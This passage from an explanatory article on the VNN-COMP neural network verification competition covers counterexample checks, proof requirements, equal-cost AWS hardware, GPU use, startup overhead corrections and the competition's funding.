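These counts combine false UNSAT answers with SAT answers whose counterexamples were missing or invalid. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug made the tool write invalid counterexamples. Its 661 errors on safeNLP almost match the number of instances in that benchmark with a valid counterexample, 662, so Agate probably answered SAT correctly on most of them but gave invalid counterexamples. This would be much less dangerous for an engineer than a false proof, but the penalty is the same.

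The new input check may also explain many of the errors by NeuralSAT and nnenum. Neither tool had a wrong answer on safeNLP in 2025, under either test. In 2026 NeuralSAT had 573 correct SAT answers and 86 wrong answers on safeNLP, a total of 659, and 662 instances had a counterexample. We would expect such a close match if NeuralSAT found the violations but submitted some inputs slightly outside the allowed range. Attacks often end at the edge of that range, where rounding the last digit can push a number over it.

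If so, the check had a large effect on the ranking. NeuralSAT scored 0 on safeNLP and came fourth overall, 88 points behind PyRAT. If NeuralSAT had given no answer on those 86 instances, it would have scored 89 on the benchmark and finished third by about one point.

### Proofs that others can check

None of these rules requires a tool to submit a proof with each UNSAT answer. Kaulen and colleagues name this requirement as a longer-term goal, as do Ladner and colleagues. The proof could list the cases into which the tool divided the problem and the bounds that rule out a violation in each. A separate, much simpler program could then check every step.

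Such a requirement would make tools support both SAT and UNSAT answers with evidence. SobolBox could no longer earn points for UNSAT answers based on samples, and the organisers could check ACT's 200 answers on ViT without waiting for a rival to find a counterexample. Rounding would still be a problem, because a proof about exact arithmetic does not automatically cover the rounded calculations a computer performs when it runs the network.

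## What does equal-cost cloud hardware equalise?

In 2020 each team ran its tool on its own computers and reported the results. The machines had 4 to 40 processors and 16 to 756 GB of memory, according to the three-year review by Brix and colleagues, so the running times were not comparable. Tools did much better in 2021 on the problems that both editions shared, but Bak and colleagues could not tell how much of the gain in speed came from better methods and how much from better hardware.

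Since 2021 the organisers have run every tool themselves on machines rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Each team picks one machine type from a short list of types that are supposed to cost about the same per hour. Equal prices and time limits mean that the most that can be spent on computing for an instance is the same for every tool. At three dollars an hour, the 116 seconds allowed for an ACAS Xu instance cost about ten cents.

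Some verifiers need ordinary processors (CPUs), some need graphics cards (GPUs) and some need both. A GPU can carry out thousands of simple calculations at once, while CPUs are better at varied tasks that depend on one another, so there is no obvious way to decide how many CPUs should count as equal to one GPU. Under the equal-cost rule, the organisers in effect use Amazon's prices to make that comparison.

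### The machine types and their prices

| Machine type | Virtual processors | Memory | Graphics card | Years on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r5.12xlarge | 48 | 384 GB | none | 2021, possibly 2022 |
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB | 2021–2026 |
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | none | 2022–2026 |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB | 2022–2026 |
| t2.large | 2 | 8 GB | none | 2022 |

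Müller and colleagues list r5.12xlarge among the instance types available in 2022, but the three-year review, by the same five people, marks it as not offered that year. No tool ran on it in 2022, so the discrepancy doesn't affect any result.

In 2022, the t2.large was much weaker than the other instance types and was the only one that didn't cost about three dollars an hour. The three tools that used it took the last three places. The 2023 results show one of them, FastBATLLNN, on a t2.large again, although Brix and colleagues no longer list that type as available. FastBATLLNN's team submitted the same version of the code in both years, so the organisers may have kept the old machine.

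Bak and colleagues give a price of three dollars an hour for 2021, and Müller and colleagues give about the same for 2022. The hardware rules for 2023 to 2026 still describe the machines as equal in cost but no longer state a price. Amazon sets a separate price for each machine type and region and can change it, so the 2021 and 2022 figures don't show that the types still cost the same. In practice, only the relative price of m5.16xlarge and g5.8xlarge matters, because no ranked tool has used p3.2xlarge since 2022.

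The range of machine types last grew in 2022, and the list has not changed since 2023. The organisers still count a broader range among the recent improvements in their reports for 2024, 2025 and 2026.

### Why teams wanted a mixed machine

In 2021 teams had to choose between many processors and a graphics card (GPU), because the GPU machine, p3.2xlarge, had only a sixth as many processors as the CPU machine. This was a handicap for tools that divide their work between CPU and GPU. ERAN, from ETH Zurich and the University of Illinois, computed bounds on the GPU and passed harder parts of the problem to an optimisation program on the CPU. Its developers reported that one held up the other on the AWS machine. The alpha-beta-CROWN team described the machine's processors as weak but still used them for exact optimisation on some benchmarks. It expected this method to help more on a machine with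 both a strong CPU and a strong GPU.

The g5.8xlarge, added in 2022, has four times as many processors as the p3.2xlarge, twice the memory, and a graphics card with more memory. It is still a compromise because it has half as many processors as the m5.16xlarge. Bak and colleagues had also suggested letting teams use different hardware for each benchmark, but the published results still list one machine type per tool.

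### Does the machine decide the ranking?

| Year | Places on machines with a GPU | Places on machines without one |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1 and both third places | 2, 5–12 |
| 2022 | 1–3 | 4–11 |
| 2023 | 1, 4 | 2, 3, 5–7 |
| 2024 | 1, 6–8 | 2–5 |
| 2025 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3, 6, 7 |
| 2026 | 1–8, 10, 13 | 9, 11, 12 |

The winner has used a GPU machine every year since 2021, but the machines used by the other high-placed tools have changed. In 2024, the tools in second to fifth place ran on the CPU instance m5.16xlarge. In 2026, the top eight tools all ran on the GPU instance g5.8xlarge.

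GPUs can help because the leading tools' bound calculations and case splits involve large batches of similar arithmetic, which a GPU can process together. Brix and colleagues list GPU use among the successful trends of the competition's first three years.

The rankings still can't show how large the advantage is, because each team chooses a single machine type to suit its tool. The two groups therefore differ in method as well as hardware. In 2026 the three tools on m5.16xlarge were nnenum (which entered about half of the regular benchmarks), SobolBox (which relies on samples) and SuperSimple (which is deliberately minimal). None of them would be an obvious candidate for first place on any machine, though SuperSimple finished ahead of two tools that had a GPU.

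The 2024 results understate what GPU tools could do. Brix and colleagues added a note that NeuralSAT and CORA had lost points for correct answers because the answers were in an unexpected file format. Both tools ran on g5.8xlarge and took the bottom two places. A year later, on the same machine type, they came second and fourth. NeVer2, the only other tool below first place to run on a GPU machine in 2024, probably did not use the graphics card, since its developers list only a CPU as its hardware.

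Tools that switched machines offer a slightly better comparison. PyRAT earned 77 per cent of the available points on m5.16xlarge in 2025 and 76 per cent on g5.8xlarge in 2026. NNV made the same switch a year earlier, and its share rose from 44 to 50 per cent. That gain disappears under the more lenient of the two tests for counterexamples that the organisers used in 2025. NNV also had little to gain from a GPU, since only one of its methods uses one. Neither case is strong evidence about hardware, because the benchmarks, the rival tools and the two verifiers all changed between editions. Isolating the effect of hardware would require running the same version of a tool on the same instances on both machine types.

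Tools also differ in how well they use hardware of equal cost. RPM, a Stanford tool that entered in 2021, could not divide its work among several processors, so it left most of the 48 on its machine unused. The competition rewards good programming as well as good methods. This is reasonable if the aim is to help engineers choose a tool, but a promising method can score poorly because its implementation is at an early stage.

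Tools given the same computing time may also provide guarantees of different strength. ERAN allowed for rounding errors in most of its calculations, and Bak and colleagues say this can be up to 64 times slower than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A proof earned 10 points with or without this protection. PyRAT's developers say that their tool accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU. They may have given up some of that protection for speed when they moved to a GPU machine, and they had no scoring incentive to keep it.

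### Startup overhead

A verifier must load its software, and sometimes acquire the GPU, before it can begin work. Müller and colleagues say that this startup can take about five seconds, while some instances need less than a second of verification. VNN-COMP starts the tool afresh for every instance, whereas an engineer would start it once and check many properties.

The organisers therefore estimate each tool's startup overhead by running the tool on trivial networks, where there is almost nothing to verify, and taking the shortest running time. In 2021 and 2022 they subtracted this overhead from the measured times, which affected scores because the fastest tools received bonus points. The bonus ended in 2023, and since then they have used the overhead only to adjust the time limits.

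The adjustment matters most when the limit is short. Kaulen and colleagues report overheads in 2025 from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 14.2 seconds for NNV. Each safeNLP instance has a limit of 20 seconds:

| | nnenum | NNV |
|---|---|---|
| Startup overhead | 0.9 s | 14.2 s |
| Time left for verification without a correction | 19.1 s | 5.8 s |
| Time for verification with the correction | 20 s | 20 s |
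| Total running time allowed with the correction | 20.9 s | 34.2 s |

Without the correction, overhead would take up 71 per cent of NNV's allowed time on safeNLP, 12 per cent on ACAS Xu and 0.4 per cent on an instance with a one-hour limit. In 2024 NNV's overhead was 23.5 seconds, so without the correction it would have run out of time on a safeNLP instance before starting work.

The overhead estimate is the shortest time observed, so one unusually short run can set it for the whole competition, and a tool loses verification time whenever it starts more slowly than in that run. The estimate is also measured on trivial networks, so it leaves out the extra time needed to load and prepare a large one. NeuralSAT's estimated overhead was 0.3 seconds in 2024 and 5.9 seconds in 2025, on the same machine type. If the 2024 figure was several seconds too low, the tool lost a substantial part of each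 20-second limit.

Repeated startup also wastes computing time. NNV's overhead in 2025 would add up to more than four hours over the 1,080 safeNLP instances. In their three-year review, Brix and colleagues proposed giving tools a whole batch of properties at once, as would happen in ordinary use. Batch processing was still on the organisers' list of ideas in 2026.

### The shared third place of 2021

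The overhead correction once helped to decide a place on the podium. ERAN could run in two modes and started in 3.7 seconds on the CPU but 7.1 seconds on the GPU. The organisers' method used the shorter time for all its runs, so ERAN's GPU runs appeared more than three seconds slower than they should have. The organisers then calculated the scores again with a separate overhead for each mode:

| Tool | Score with one overhead | Score with separate overheads |
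|---|---|---|
| ERAN | 581.1 | 643.4 |
| OVAL (University of Oxford) | 582.0 | 581.8 |

A few seconds could matter this much because of the speed bonus. On a benchmark of digit classifiers, ERAN and Imperial College London's VeriNet each solved 58 instances. With separate overheads, ERAN was among the fastest on 56 of them and got a benchmark score of 98.4. VeriNet received no bonus and got 82.4.

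With a single overhead, the order of ERAN and OVAL also depended on how the organisers treated contradictory answers. They tried a majority vote and a method that counted an answer as wrong only if one tool contradicted all the others. Because reasonable choices gave different results, they awarded both tools third place.

### From installation script to result

The organisers run every tool centrally, so each team supplies scripts that install its tool, prepare an instance and run the tool on it.

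In 2021 the organisers started these scripts by hand. Many installations failed at first, and the organisers and teams exchanged messages until the installations worked. Licence files for commercial software added to the work. The organisers spent two weeks running the tools. They then sent the results to the teams for review and sometimes had to repeat a benchmark.

An automated system replaced most of this in 2022. On a website, a team enters the address and exact version of its code, along with any extra installation steps. The system rents a new AWS machine, installs the tool, runs it on selected benchmarks and shuts the machine down. The team can follow the output live and correct any errors. On the 2025 submission website, researchers could create an account and submit either a tool or a benchmark.

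Teams could repeat these tests for free, as often as necessary, on the same machine types as in the final evaluation. This equalised access to the hardware before the deadline, which the choice of machines alone could not do. A small group without a suitable GPU could check in advance whether its tool ran out of memory or time.

Two tools with equal hardware costs can still differ in total cost because of software licences. In 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues, alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT used the commercial optimisation program Gurobi, while CORA and NNV required MATLAB. An engineer who wants to reproduce these tools' results may have to pay for a licence as well as the machine.

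### Who pays, and for how long?

Outside funders have covered the computing costs:

- 2021: Lu Jin Family Foundation, which also paid for cash prizes
- 2022: the SRI Lab at ETH Zurich, which paid for the teams' test runs
- 2024: CEA-List
- 2025: CEA-List and MathWorks
- 2026: SafeIntelligence and MathWorks

Some of these funders had an interest in the results. ETH Zurich entered MN-BaB, which came second in 2022. CEA-List develops PyRAT, and MathWorks sells MATLAB. There is no sign that any of them influenced the scores. The organisers publish the result files and scoring scripts, so others can check the calculations.

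The competition has become more expensive to run as it has grown. The time limits of all benchmarks in 2026 add up to 147.5 hours. At three dollars an hour, a tool that used all of that time would cost about $440 to run, and thirteen such tools would cost about $5,750. The same calculation for 2021, with twelve tools and nine benchmarks of at most six hours each, gives about $1,900. Actual runs cost less when tools finish early or skip benchmarks, but test runs and repeated runs add to the total.

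Ladner and colleagues say that running all submissions on AWS is expensive. In 2026 the organisers responded by publishing the evaluation platform as open-source software. Teams can now install it on their own servers and run the competition's procedure in a Docker container, which packages a program with the software it needs. This lets them find most installation errors without spending the organisers' budget.

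A tool that finishes in time on a laboratory server may still fail on AWS in the competition, because the container reproduces the software environment but not the processors or the graphics card. A counterexample may also pass the check on one machine and fail it on another. Local testing favours groups that own good hardware. The organisers acknowledge that they assume every participant has access to a server, and they ask teams to tell them if one does not.

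The platform would also make it easier for the organisers to leave AWS, which they mention as a possibility. They would then have to decide again what to equalise. Running every tool on one server with a strong CPU and a strong GPU would give the teams that complained in 2021 the identical hardware they wanted. But a tool that cannot use a GPU would no longer get extra processors in place of one.
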